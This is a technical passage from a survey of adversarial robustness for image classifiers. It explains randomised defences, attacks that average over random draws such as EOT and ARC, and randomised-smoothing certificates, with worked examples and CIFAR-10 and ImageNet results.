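r · (size of the gradient) + r² D²/8,

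where D is the largest distance between the weight vectors of any two classes. In the three-example case, this exceeds the true rise by less than 0.1%. For a deep network it covers changes to the features, and it becomes a statement about images only with a proved limit on how fast the features change with the input. Flatness plays no part in the bound. A network can have low curvature and still have a steep gradient at a particular image.

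### A bound that treats the weights as random

In a line of work parallel to the Taylor method, much the same group uses random weights to prove something about the trained network. Jin, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *S2O*, extend a paper of 2022 with a bound from PAC-Bayes theory, which limits the error on new data through the behaviour of a network whose weights are random. The random noise may be correlated from one weight to another. For m training examples and a network with n layers, the result has the form

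robust error on new data ≤ robust error on the training data at margin κ + O( √( (A − Σ log det R_l + log(nm/q)) / (κ²m) ) ),

with probability at least 1 − q over the training sample. The robust error is the share of inputs for which some allowed alteration causes a mistake. On the training data, an input also counts as a mistake if the right class leads by no more than κ. R_l is the correlation matrix of the noise in layer l, and A grows with the size of the weights, the attack radius and the strength of the correlations.

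This theorem bounds the worst-case error of the network with its noise removed, but the bound is hard to turn into a useful number. A contains the product of the squared factors by which each layer can stretch its input. For ten layers with a factor of 2 each, that product is about a million, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so the margin would have to be very large to keep the bound below 100%. The training error on the right-hand side also depends on the worst alteration of every training image, and an attack can only underestimate that error.

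Jin and colleagues conclude from the theorem that training should reduce the correlations. For two weights with correlation r, the determinant of R is 1 − r² and its largest eigenvalue is 1 + |r|. These are 0.19 and 1.9 at r = 0.9, and both are 1 at r = 0, which gives a smaller bound. But the noise exists only in the proof, where one could choose it to be uncorrelated. That choice minimises the bound for any given weights, so it is unclear how lowering an estimated correlation improves the guarantee.

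S2O estimates the correlations from the curvature of the loss. It keeps one of the two factors in that estimate and adds a penalty on that factor's size to ordinary adversarial training. Jin and colleagues report better measured robustness under attack on several data sets and network designs, but the theorem does not certify those gains.

### Learning a distribution of perturbations

Dong and colleagues put the randomness in the perturbations and let the attacker choose its form. For each training image x_i, their adversarial distributional training looks for a probability distribution p_i over the alterations δ in the perturbation set. The problem is

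min over θ of the average over i of max over p_i of { E[ L(θ; x_i + δ, y_i) ] + λ H(p_i) }.

H is the entropy, which is larger the more widely p_i spreads its probability. If the shape of p_i is unrestricted, the attacker does best by giving each alteration a probability proportional to exp(loss/λ). Without the entropy term, the attacker would do best by putting all the probability on the single worst alteration, and the method would be ordinary adversarial training.

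If three possible alterations have losses of 1, 0.9 and 0, and λ is 0.1, the attacker gives them probabilities of about 73%, 27% and 0.003%, so training works on the two harmful ones together. The first alteration's probability approaches 100% as λ shrinks. If λ grows instead, the three probabilities become nearly equal and training wastes effort on the harmless alteration. This fits the experiments, in which robustness generally rose with λ and then fell. *Adversarially Robust Learning via Entropic Regularization* (Jagatap, Joshi and colleagues, 2020) likewise trains on samples from a distribution that favours high-loss points close to each training image.

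These distributions differ from the data distributions in a Wasserstein ball. Each p_i belongs to one image and keeps all its probability within ε of that image, so the attacker cannot move one image less in order to move another further than ε. The altered images pooled over the whole training set do form a data distribution, but it always lies in the W∞ ball of radius ε, which corresponds to ordinary adversarial training. The method has no budget ρ and no dual bound.

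The average loss under p_i never exceeds the worst loss in the perturbation set, so it cannot serve as a certificate. If p_i puts 1% of its probability on alterations with a loss of 5 and the rest on alterations with a loss of 0.1, the average is only 0.149. Dong and colleagues prove a theorem about the training step. It shows that the trainer can hold p_i fixed while updating the weights, just as WRM holds its altered inputs fixed, under smoothness conditions and if only one distribution attains the maximum. The theorem assumes the exact maximum, which they acknowledge they cannot reach.

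In practice, p_i comes from a family that can be optimised. The basic version draws Gaussian noise with an adjustable mean and spread for each pixel value, passes it through the tanh function, which maps any number to between −1 and 1, and multiplies the result by ε. Seven steps of gradient ascent adjust the means and spreads. Each step uses five noise samples, so it takes about five times as much computation as a PGD step. A version that needs less computation uses a second network to output the means and spreads for any image. Another uses that network to turn random numbers directly into alterations. This allows any shape of distribution, but the entropy then has no formula, so the method maximises a lower bound on it.

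They compared all three on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255. In the last column, an image counts as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack they tried.

| Training method | Unaltered images | PGD, 100 steps | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training with PGD | 86.91% | 49.40% | 48.26% |
| Distribution fitted to each image | 86.89% | 51.69% | 50.56% |
| Network that outputs means and spreads | 87.82% | 51.26% | 50.04% |
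| Network that outputs alterations | 88.00% | 51.23% | 49.81% |
| Feature scattering | 89.98% | 68.81% | 37.40% |

The learned distributions were hardly stronger than PGD as attacks. On a network from ordinary adversarial training, the basic version reduced accuracy to 49.97%, and 20-step PGD reduced it to 50.03%. Dong and colleagues attribute the benefit of training with the distributions to variety, which they say flattens the loss around each image. Part of the benefit came from a weak baseline. When they gave ordinary adversarial training early stopping and a better regularisation setting, on a somewhat larger network, the advantage under 100-step PGD shrank from 2.29 points to 0.81. Here too, the distributions are discarded after training, and the finished network is fixed.

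Feature scattering, an earlier defence in the same table, shows that a high score under a fixed set of attacks does not guarantee robustness to other attacks. Its accuracy under PGD with 100 steps was 68.81%, at least 17 points above every other method. An attack on the network's internal features, within the same perturbation set, then cut its accuracy to 37.45%, below that of ordinary adversarial training. The randomised methods held up against that attack, but their scores do not rule out another attack that would reduce their accuracy too.

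## Classifiers that stay random when they predict

The methods in the previous section discard their noise once training ends. Other defences keep drawing random numbers at prediction time, so the same image can get different answers on different occasions. The argument for them, which comes from game theory, is that an attacker who doesn't know which of several classifiers will be used may find no alteration that fools them all.

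*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example. Half of the data points are labelled "minus" and lie at 0 on a line. The other half are labelled "plus" and are split equally between −1 and 1. The attacker can move each point by at most 1. Classifier L labels points below −0.5 "plus", classifier R labels points above 0.5 "plus", and each labels all other points "minus".

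The attacker can fool L on a point at 0 by moving it to −1, or fool R by moving it to 1. Each move fools only one classifier, so if a fair coin decides which classifier answers, the attacker succeeds half the time. The coin doesn't help with the "plus" points, because the attacker can move them to 0, where both classifiers answer "minus". The error rate under attack is 100% for either classifier alone and 75% for the coin toss. On unaltered data, it is 25% for all three.

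### What the attacker knows before the draw

For a classifier that draws its weights θ at random, Meunier and colleagues define the error rate under attack as

average over the data of [ max over δ in S of E_θ[ error(θ; x + δ, y) ] ].

The maximum is outside the average over θ because the attacker knows every classifier and its probability but has to choose δ before the draw. If the attacker could see the draw first, the maximum would be inside, and the result would be the average of the classifiers' separate error rates under attack. That average is never lower than the error rate of the best single classifier under attack, and in the example it is 100%. The defence therefore works only if the attacker has to commit to an input before learning which classifier was drawn.

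The attacker can randomise too. If the attacker always moves the points at 0 to 1, a defender who learns this can use L alone and cut the error rate to 50%. If the attacker instead moves them to −1 or 1 with equal probability, the error rate is 75% whatever probabilities the defender gives to L and R. Neither side can then gain by changing only its own strategy, a situation game theorists call a mixed Nash equilibrium.

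Meunier and colleagues prove that something close to this always exists. With μ for the defender's probabilities over classifiers,

inf over μ of max over P of E[ loss ] = max over P of inf over μ of E[ loss ],

where P ranges over the distributions the attacker can produce by moving every point at most ε. This set is the W∞ ball of ordinary adversarial training. On the left, the defender commits first and the attacker responds to the mixture. On the right, the attacker commits first. Since the two sides are equal, the defender loses nothing by publishing the probabilities. A defender who has to pick a single classifier may lose a lot, as the gap between 100% and 75% in the example shows. The theorem needs a bounded, non-negative loss that meets a mild continuity condition. With two labels, classification error qualifies if the classifiers' scores are continuous and a tie counts as an error.

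The theorem guarantees that a nearly optimal mixture exists, but finding it requires computing the worst alteration of each input, which is usually NP-hard. Meunier and colleagues instead trained mixtures of ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 against an approximate attack on the whole mixture. Accuracy under attack was a little over one percentage point higher than with a single adversarially trained network. Training took about four times as long with two networks and twelve times as long with four. They reported the better of two runs for each set-up and wrote that precise conclusions were difficult to draw.

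### A mixture that beats a given classifier

In *Randomization matters*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) had earlier made what sounds like a stronger claim, that a mixture can outperform any fixed classifier. They assume two labels and an attacker who does not randomise. They also penalise the attacker by λ times either the amount of data moved or the average distance moved, with λ between 0 and 1.

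Their first theorem is that no fixed classifier and attack can each be the best response to the other. When the attacker is penalised for each point moved, the best attack moves only points close enough to the decision boundary to cross it. Once they cross, the strip on each side of the boundary contains only points that belong on the other side. The best classifier for the attacked data therefore swaps its answers in both strips. The old attack no longer works against this new classifier, so the attacker has to find another.

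The second theorem concerns a mixture that uses the original classifier with probability α and the swapped one otherwise. Take λ = 0.3 and α = 0.8. Against the original alone, moving a point across the boundary scores 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 for the attacker. Against the mixture, the same move fools only the original and scores 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. Some points further from the boundary can now be moved into a strip where the swapped classifier is wrong. The attacker doesn't move them, because the swapped classifier is used only 20% of the time and the gain of 0.2 is less than the penalty of 0.3.

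The theorem requires α to be greater than both λ and 1 − λ. As λ shrinks towards zero, α has to approach 1, and the mixture turns back into the original classifier. The mixture's guaranteed advantage therefore disappears against an attacker who can move points without penalty, as most robustness tests assume.

### When a fixed classifier does just as well

*On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) shows that with two labels and no such penalty, for every randomised classifier there is a fixed one that does at least as well under attack.

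To see why, let p(x) be the probability that the randomised classifier answers "plus" at x. Each threshold t between 0 and 1 gives a fixed classifier that answers "plus" wherever p(x) is above t. Suppose the attacker can raise p to at most 0.3 at some "minus" point. The randomised classifier is then wrong there 30% of the time. A fixed classifier is wrong there if its threshold is below 0.3, as 30% of thresholds are. The same reasoning works for "plus" points. Averaged over all thresholds, the fixed classifiers therefore have the same error rate under attack as the randomised one, so at least one of them does no worse than the randomised one.

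In the example with L and R, p is 0.5 at the two ends of the line and 0 in the middle. Thresholds below 0.5 give a classifier with a 100% error rate under attack. Higher thresholds give one that always answers "minus" and has a 50% error rate. The average is 75%, the same as for the coin toss. Always answering "minus" is more robust than tossing the coin, although it doubles the error rate on unaltered data. But this classifier is neither L nor R, and a mixture can still beat every classifier in a restricted family. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues work out when it does.

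The threshold argument fails with three or more classes. Suppose three equally common classes sit at the corners of a triangle with sides of length 1.8, and the attacker can move any point by up to 1. The attacker can move any two classes to the midpoint between them, 0.9 from each corner, but can't bring all three together, because even the centre is 1.04 from each corner. A fixed classifier has to assign each midpoint to one class, so it can fully protect only one class, and its error rate under attack is at least 2/3. A randomised classifier can choose between the two classes at each midpoint with equal probability, which keeps the error rate at 1/2. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (2025) constructs several distributions on which randomising significantly lowers the best achievable error rate.

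### Replacing the draws with a fixed vote

Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Adversarial Loss*, give a general way to remove randomness from a classifier. They draw the random numbers t times in advance, keep them, and let the resulting t fixed classifiers vote on every input. The 2024 preprint of the paper shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ over those draws,

error rate of the fixed vote under attack ≤ δ + q(η), if t = (100/η²) · log(N/δ).

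N is the number of alterations the attacker can make to one input. The term q(η) is the share of inputs on which some allowed alteration makes the randomised classifier wrong with probability at least ½ − η.

If an alteration makes the randomised classifier wrong in 40% of draws, the chance that most of t draws are wrong falls exponentially as t grows. The number of draws therefore has to grow only with the logarithm of N to make it unlikely that any of the N alterations makes the majority vote wrong. But at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 levels, so N can reach 17^3072, whose logarithm is about 8,704. With η = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives 87 million draws. Using Hoeffding's inequality with its exact constants reduces this to about 436,000, which is still far too many to run on every image.

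In principle, then, a classifier needs no randomness at prediction on inputs where it is wrong clearly less than half the time under every alteration. The theorem does not help when the error probability is one half, as in the triangle. There, a fixed vote would assign each meeting place to one class, and the error rate would rise back to at least 2/3. The vote's error rate can also be higher than the randomised classifier's average error probability. If that average is 10% under attack, q(0.1) can be as high as 25%, because it counts in full any input misclassified in 40% of draws.

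Ahmadi and colleagues tested the idea on a 2023 defence by Dong and Xu that replaces some of a network's filters with random ones and draws new ones for each prediction. They trained 11 ResNet-18 networks, each with its own fixed random filters, and compared their vote with a vote over 30 fresh draws in the original defence. On CIFAR-10, the fixed vote had 63.02% accuracy under PGD and 66.96% under AutoAttack, compared with 62.49% and 65.91% for the fresh draws. AutoAttack is normally stronger than PGD, so its higher figures mean it missed adversarial examples that PGD found. The fixed vote's small lead is therefore weak evidence. The theorem does not cover this result either, because each network was trained with its own filters and the vote used only 11 networks.

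### Attacking the average over the draws

An attacker who must act before the random draw does best by maximising the average error over all draws. Errors have no useful gradient, so the standard attack, expectation over transformation (EOT), instead raises the average loss by averaging gradients over many draws at each step.

An evaluator who uses one draw per step can get a very different result. Suppose that raising a certain pixel value increases the average loss with a slope of 0.1, while the slope in single draws varies around this value with a standard deviation of 1. If the variation follows a normal distribution, a single draw gives the correct sign only 54% of the time, compared with 84% for the mean of 100 draws and 99.9% for the mean of 1,000. PGD in the ℓ∞ norm uses only the sign, so with single draws many of its steps cancel out, and the weakened attack makes the defence look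 strong.

Athalye and colleagues found this problem in several of the 2018 defences they broke. Dhillon and colleagues switched off random units in the network and tested this defence against a single-step gradient attack. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over ten random draws at each step, which reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy to 0% at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.031, about 8/255. Xie and colleagues randomly resized and padded each image. They attacked a small set of fixed resizing patterns and dismissed an attack on many more as computationally impossible. Accuracy was 32.8% under their strongest attack and 0% under EOT. Guo and colleagues rebuilt images from randomly chosen pixels or from patches of clean images, and reported over 60% accuracy. These operations have no usable gradient, so Athalye and colleagues combined EOT with an approximate gradient, which again reduced accuracy to 0%.

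For the resizing defence, they counted an attack as successful only if the network was wrong in all ten draws. This test is demanding, since an altered image that fools the network in 90% of draws passes only 35% of the time.

### Random transformations under stronger attacks

Raff and colleagues proposed a more elaborate defence in 2019, the Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT), which applies many random changes to each image in random order. They reported 24 times the robust accuracy of earlier defences. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, rebuilt BaRT for Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and attacked it at an ℓ∞ radius of 16/255.

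The original evaluation attacked the classifier using gradients from small networks trained to imitate each transformation, which left 52.32% accuracy. Computing gradients as if the transformations left the image unchanged lowered accuracy further, to 36.49%, and using the exact gradient wherever one existed lowered it to 25.24%. The imitations were poor partly because each output pixel depended only on input pixels fewer than 11 places away, whereas cropping can move pixels much further across an image 224 pixels wide.

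Sitawarin and colleagues then tried to build the strongest random-transformation defence they could. They used only transformations with exact gradients and tuned the transformations' settings automatically. The ordinary EOT attack left the defence with 70.79% accuracy on Imagenette, and their own attack left it with 6.34%.

EOT computes a loss for each draw and averages the losses, whereas their attack averages the raw class scores over the draws and then raises the highest wrong score relative to the right one. This tracks the defence's decision more closely, because the defence averages the network's class probabilities over several draws before picking a class. The gradients also vary less from draw to draw. Changing how gradients pass through the network and combining several kinds of momentum made the search steadier still. The momentum change alone brought accuracy down to 23%, and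 the other changes without momentum brought it down to 51%.

| Defence | Test images | Accuracy under the earlier attack | Accuracy under the stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0.0% |
| Random image reconstruction | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| BaRT, rebuilt | Imagenette | 52.32% | 25.24% |
| Tuned random transformations | Imagenette | 70.79% | 6.34% |
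| Tuned random transformations | CIFAR-10 | 33.83% | 29.91% |

The last row shows that the correction is not always large. On CIFAR-10, the tuned defence kept real resistance to every attack in the study, and adversarial training raised its accuracy to 41.30%. Fixed networks trained with the method of Mądry and colleagues and with TRADES reached 45.30% and 46.89%. On Imagenette, adversarial training brought the random defence's accuracy to only 8.68%, while the same two methods gave fixed networks 37.10% and 33.19%. Sitawarin and colleagues attribute the difference to the computation needed to attack a random model. Their attack needed more than a thousand steps before accuracy levelled off, but they could run only 50 during training.

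AutoAttack did badly against these defences even with EOT, leaving 85.46% accuracy on Imagenette. It usually stops as soon as the model makes a mistake, and with a random model the mistake may be due to a lucky draw.

### Why averaging the loss can also fail

For a mixture of a few classifiers, the attacker can compute the average over the draws exactly, without sampling noise. Pinot and colleagues did this when they tested their method on CIFAR-10. They trained one network adversarially, trained a second on adversarial examples against the first, and used the second for 20% of predictions. Under PGD at 8/255, the mixture had 55% accuracy, compared with 42% for a single adversarially trained network.

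*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) shows that the test was still too weak. Suppose an input sits at (0, 0) and the attacker can move it by an ℓ2 distance of 1. One linear classifier fails when the first coordinate reaches 0.9, and another fails when the second does. Moving the input to (1, 0) fools one classifier, so the attack succeeds in half of the draws. But the two gradients are equally large, so their average points diagonally. PGD moves the input in that direction to about (0.71, 0.71), where both classifiers are still right. If the two gradients pointed in opposite directions, they would cancel and PGD would not move the input. A training method that makes the classifiers' gradients differ can therefore raise measured accuracy by weakening the attack.

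Dbouk and Shanbhag designed an attack called ARC for such mixtures. For linear classifiers with two classes, they prove that if all the classifiers are right on an input and an allowed alteration can fool at least one of them, ARC finds such an alteration. In tests on CIFAR-10 with five network designs, ARC pushed the accuracy of mixtures trained with Pinot and colleagues' method below that of a single adversarially trained network. This removes the main experimental evidence that the trained mixtures were more robust, but it doesn't refute the theorem on mixtures, which concerns exact best responses and an attacker who is penalised for each move. Work on randomised ensembles continues, for example in *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* (2026) by Memarzadehsaghezi, Hashemi and colleagues.

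### Repeated attempts

The game in these theorems ends after one prediction per input. An attacker who can submit the same altered image again gets a fresh draw each time. If each draw independently gives a 5% chance of an error, the chance of at least one error in 50 tries is

1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 92%.

A standard evaluation would still report the average accuracy on that image, which is 95%. Retries matter when a single error is enough for the attacker, as it is for someone trying to get a forbidden picture past an upload filter. Against the coin toss between L and R, an attacker with five tries on a point at 0 succeeds at least once 97% of the time, which removes nearly all of the advantage of randomising.

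Sitawarin and colleagues did not study this kind of attacker, but they did test a stricter counting rule. When they counted an Imagenette image as lost after any single error during the AutoAttack run, accuracy was 77.34% instead of 85.46%. An attack designed for retries would look for alterations that make the classifier err at least occasionally, and would not need a high average error.

Taking a majority vote over fresh draws makes retries less useful but doesn't rule them out. If each draw has a 5% chance of being wrong, a vote of 11 draws is wrong about six times in a million, and at least one of 50 tries succeeds about 0.03% of the time. If each draw has a 45% chance of being wrong, the same vote is wrong 37% of the time, and at least one of 50 tries is almost certain to succeed.

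A vote over draws fixed in advance always gives the same answer to the same input, so an attacker gains nothing by resubmitting it. The attacker can still try different alterations, and one that causes errors on most of the fixed draws will work every time. The fixed vote therefore solves the problem only if the right class wins a majority for every alteration in the perturbation set. Computing the noise from the image itself also gives identical images identical answers, but unlike fixing the draws, it lets the attacker get a new draw by changing one unimportant pixel.

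## Certificates for single inputs and the gap to accuracy under attack

A majority vote over random draws can do more than make repeated attempts less useful. If the randomness is Gaussian noise added to the input, the size of the majority also limits how little an attacker needs to change the input to alter the result. Randomised smoothing uses this to produce pointwise certificates. It takes any base classifier f and builds a smoothed classifier g, which returns the class that f gives most often to noisy copies of the input:

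g(x) = the class c with the highest P( f(x + noise) = c ).

The noise is independent for each pixel value, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Lecuyer and colleagues proved the first guarantee for this vote, and Li and colleagues proved a stronger one. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter then found the largest radius that can be proved from the vote alone (*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, 2019).

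### From a majority to a radius

Suppose f assigns class A to a share p of the noisy copies of x, where p is above one half. An attacker adds a change δ of length r, so the noisy copies now scatter around x + δ. The smoothed classifier keeps its answer if f still assigns A to more than half of them. The proof uses no information about f except p, so it must assume the worst-case arrangement of the points that f assigns to A.

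The further a point lies in the direction of δ, the higher the ratio of its likelihood as a noisy copy of the altered input to its likelihood as a noisy copy of the original. The shift takes the most votes from A if all of A's points lie where this ratio is lowest. The worst possible f therefore has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, with A on the side facing away from δ and another class on the other side. This step is a version of the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics.

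Only the noise along δ now matters, and it is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Write Φ(t) for the share of a standard normal distribution below t, and Φ⁻¹ for the inverse, which turns a share back into t. For A to win a share p of the original votes, the boundary must be at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. The attack moves the centre of the noise a distance r towards the boundary, which leaves A with a share of

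Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ ).

This is more than one half exactly when r is below

R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.326 and the radius is 1.16. An attack of length 1 leaves A with at least 63% of the votes, and an attack of length 1.16 could produce a tie. If A won only 60% of the original votes, the radius would be 0.13.

The proof assumes nothing about f, which can be a ReLU network of any size or even random. The certificates of Sinha and colleagues require a smooth loss, but here the noise provides the smoothness. Cohen and colleagues also prove that p alone cannot certify a larger radius, because the flat-boundary classifier matches the observed votes and changes its prediction just beyond R. If the share q of the second most common class is also known, the radius becomes (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), which is at least as large as R.

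### Estimating the vote

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. Their procedure runs the base network on 100 noisy copies of the input to choose a candidate class. It then runs the network on 100,000 fresh copies and computes a lower confidence bound on the candidate's share. If the bound is above one half, the procedure uses it to compute R. Otherwise it abstains. The chance of returning a false certificate is at most α, which they set to 0.001.

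Using the confidence bound instead of the observed share of copies that agree makes the radius smaller. With σ = 0.5, an observed share of 0.99 would give a radius of 1.16. If 99,000 of 100,000 copies agree, the bound is about 0.989 and the radius is 1.15. If 99 of 100 copies agree, the bound is 0.911 and the radius is 0.67.

The number of samples also limits the radius that can be certified. A class with share p wins n draws in a row with probability pⁿ, so even if all n copies agree, one can rule out only shares below α^(1/n). For 100,000 copies and α = 0.001, this bound is 0.99993, so the certified radius can't exceed about 3.8σ. The limit applies even to a classifier that gives the same answer everywhere, whose true radius is infinite. Raising the limit to 5σ would take about 24 million copies.

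Predicting without a certificate takes much less computation. The procedure draws fewer copies and returns the leading class only if its lead over the second is statistically significant. At α = 0.001, it abstains on a count of 60 to 40 but has more than enough evidence to answer at 6,000 to 4,000. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, the classifier abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000. A prediction with 100 copies took 0.15 seconds, compared with 110 seconds for a certificate.

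The certificate covers g, the vote over infinitely many draws, but a deployed system can run only the sampled version. Just inside the certified radius, an attacker may be able to push A's share down to barely above one half. In that case g still returns A, but the sampled prediction will usually abstain. Each run returns a class other than g(x) with probability at most 0.001, but over 1,000 runs with fresh noise, the chance of at least one such result could be as high as 63%.

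False certificates have little effect on a test-set average. With α = 0.001, on average at most 10 of 10,000 certificates are false, or 0.1 percentage points of certified accuracy.

### Training on attacks against the vote

A network trained only on ordinary images usually does badly on noisy ones, so no class wins the vote by much. Cohen and colleagues therefore train the base network on images with the same Gaussian noise that they use for the vote. On ImageNet, their classifier with σ = 0.25 had 67% accuracy on unaltered images and 49% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. More noise allows larger certified radii but hides more of the image. With σ = 1, certified accuracy was 12% at a radius of 3, which is above the ceiling for σ = 0.25, but accuracy on unaltered images fell to 44%.

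Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, combined smoothing with adversarial training. Their method, SmoothAdv, looks for alterations that fool the vote, not just the base network. With F(x) for the probability that the base network gives to the right class, the attacker solves

max over x′ within ε of x of −log( average over the noise of F(x′ + noise) ).

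The SmoothAdv objective takes the logarithm of the average probability, whereas expectation over transformation averages the loss itself. In a two-class problem, suppose one alteration gives the right class a probability of 0.001 in half of the draws and 0.99 in the other half, while a second gives it 0.3 in every draw. The average loss is 3.46 for the first and 1.20 for the second, so an attacker who maximises average loss chooses the first, even though it only ties the vote and the second makes every draw wrong. The SmoothAdv objective is 0.70 for the first and 1.20 for the second, so an attacker who maximises it chooses the second, which changes the prediction.

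During training, SmoothAdv draws between one and eight noise vectors for each image and alters the image with up to ten steps of gradient ascent. It uses the same vectors at every step, which makes the ascent steadier. It then adds each vector to the altered image and trains on the noisy copies.

The search during training may miss the worst alteration. Unlike with WRM, this can't make a certificate false, because Cohen and colleagues' sampling procedure computes the certificate after training. A weak search only produces a less robust network, which gets smaller certified radii.

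The next table gives certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 for four ℓ2 radii. The extra data in the last row come from ImageNet pre-training, unlabelled images, or both.

| Training of the base network | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise alone | 61% | 43% | 22% | 7% |
| SmoothAdv | 73% | 58% | 38% | 18% |
| SmoothAdv with extra data | 81% | 63% | 40% | 19% |

On ImageNet, SmoothAdv raised certified accuracy from 49% to 56% at a radius of 0.5, and from 19% to 28% at a radius of 2. Salman and colleagues took the best network for each radius from a large grid of training settings, which biases the results upward somewhat. But selection is unlikely to explain the gains on CIFAR-10, which are large and consistent. Training the base network on ordinary adversarial examples, without regard to the vote, gave noticeably lower certified accuracy.

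The ImageNet figures date from 2019 and may not be today's record. Dhar, Xia and colleagues (2026) list several later ways to enlarge smoothing certificates, including denoising, in *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity*. Their results table is a poor guide to the current best value, because it reports a certified accuracy of zero for ordinary smoothing with σ = 0.25 on ImageNet at radius 0.5, where Cohen and colleagues measured 49%.

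Other methods avoid sampling. Lai and colleagues build networks whose scores can't change faster than a known rate L as the input moves. The gap between two scores then changes by at most √2·L times the distance moved, so the certified radius is the right class's lead divided by √2·L. With L = 1, a lead of 0.6 certifies a radius of 0.42, or about 108/255. The certificate needs only one run of the network and has no probability of failure, but the limit on L restricts what the network can learn. With two million generated images added to the training data, their ImageNet network had a certified accuracy of 40.7% at 36/255 and 21.6% at 108/255, below the 56% that SmoothAdv had reached at the larger radius of 127/255.

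### The same radius in another norm

Smoothing with Gaussian noise certifies an ℓ2 radius, whereas many attacks limit the ℓ∞ norm. If an attacker changes each of d values by at most ε, the ℓ2 length of the change is at most ε√d. An ℓ2 radius of r therefore guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of r/√d. For CIFAR-10, d is 3,072, so an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 gives

0.5/√3,072 ≈ 0.0090 ≈ 2.3/255.

This is less than a third of the usual test radius of 8/255, which would require an ℓ2 radius of 1.74. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this rule in *Position*. The ℓ2 certificate alone doesn't guarantee a larger ℓ∞ radius, because changing every value by slightly more gives a change outside the certified ball. It does guarantee an ℓ1 radius of 0.5, because changes whose absolute values add up to at most 0.5 also have an ℓ2 length of at most 0.5.

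Converting an ℓ2 radius to the ℓ∞ norm gives a smaller radius as images get larger. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only 0.33/255. Ordinary image files store brightness in steps of 1/255, so an attacker limited to that ℓ∞ radius could not change a stored image at all. The certificate also covers changing a single value by nearly half its range, but it guarantees almost nothing against small changes to every pixel.

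For small ℓ∞ radii on small images, converting ℓ2 certificates to ℓ∞ can still give competitive results. Salman and colleagues certified 68.2% of CIFAR-10 images at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 using an ℓ2 radius of 0.435. The deterministic ℓ∞ methods in their comparison certified at most 63.6%. At 8/255, the CIFAR-10 results for an ℓ2 radius of 1.75 imply a certified accuracy of about 25%.

### A constant prediction may be wrong

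Cullen and colleagues object that people infer more from a certificate than it proves. A certificate proves that the prediction stays the same within some distance of the input, but not that the prediction is right or that nobody has already altered the input. Their example is a random classifier that ignores its input and favours one class with probability 0.75 everywhere. Smoothing certifies every input at a radius of 0.67σ by the formula above, but with ten equally common classes the prediction is right only 10% of the time.

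An adversarial example can have a certificate too. If σ is 0.5 and an attacker moves an image to a point where a wrong class wins 90% of the noisy votes, the procedure certifies the wrong answer at a radius of up to 0.64. The original image, if the classifier got it right, must then be at least 0.64 away, but the system's operator doesn't have the original and can't check.

Cullen and colleagues add that certificates can help an attacker, because a published radius shows which nearby alterations are not worth trying. They recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. More broadly, they worry that the word "guarantee" leads organisations to neglect other protections. They accept that incomplete protection can still improve security, but think that in practice users will probably get a false sense of safety.

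The objection applies to a certificate for one unlabelled input. Certified accuracy partly addresses this objection, because it counts an image only if the prediction is both certified and correct. The constant classifier would score 10%, however many certificates it received. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that a certificate measures the distance to a possible adversarial example when the true class is known, as in most academic tests.

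A labelled test set can also be used to estimate how many new images from the same source the guarantee will cover, though not which ones. Cohen and colleagues ran certification on 500 ImageNet images, so the sampling error on their 49% is about 4 points either way at 95% confidence. For roughly 45% to 53% of new images from that source, the smoothed classifier is right and no change shorter than 0.5 can make it wrong.

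A system can also use certificates on unlabelled inputs if we can assume a limit ε on how far the attacker alters them. It rejects every input whose certified radius is not above ε. If it accepts an altered input, the original lies within the certified radius, so the classifier would have given the original the same answer. Apart from false certificates, the attacker therefore can't make the system accept a wrong answer unless the classifier was already wrong about the original. The attacker can still cause rejections.

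With the ImageNet classifier of Cohen and colleagues and a limit of 0.5, this protection reduces the share of unaltered images that get a correct, accepted answer from 67% to about 49%, and each decision takes nearly two minutes on the hardware they used. Knowing ε is also a strong assumption, and the certificate provides no way to check it.

### Certified and attacked accuracy for the same model

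The gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack shows how much about a model's robustness remains unknown, if both figures use the same model, images, norm and radius. Many papers don't report figures that match in this way. Dhar and colleagues, for example, certify in the ℓ2 norm and attack in the ℓ∞ norm.

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) does report matching figures, for networks without smoothing. Its method trains a network to be easy to verify. One part of the loss comes from interval bound propagation, which computes lower and upper limits for every unit, layer by layer, when each pixel value may vary by up to ε. The other part trains the network to give attacked images the same class probabilities that a teacher gives the original images. The teacher is a network of the same design that has already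 had adversarial training.

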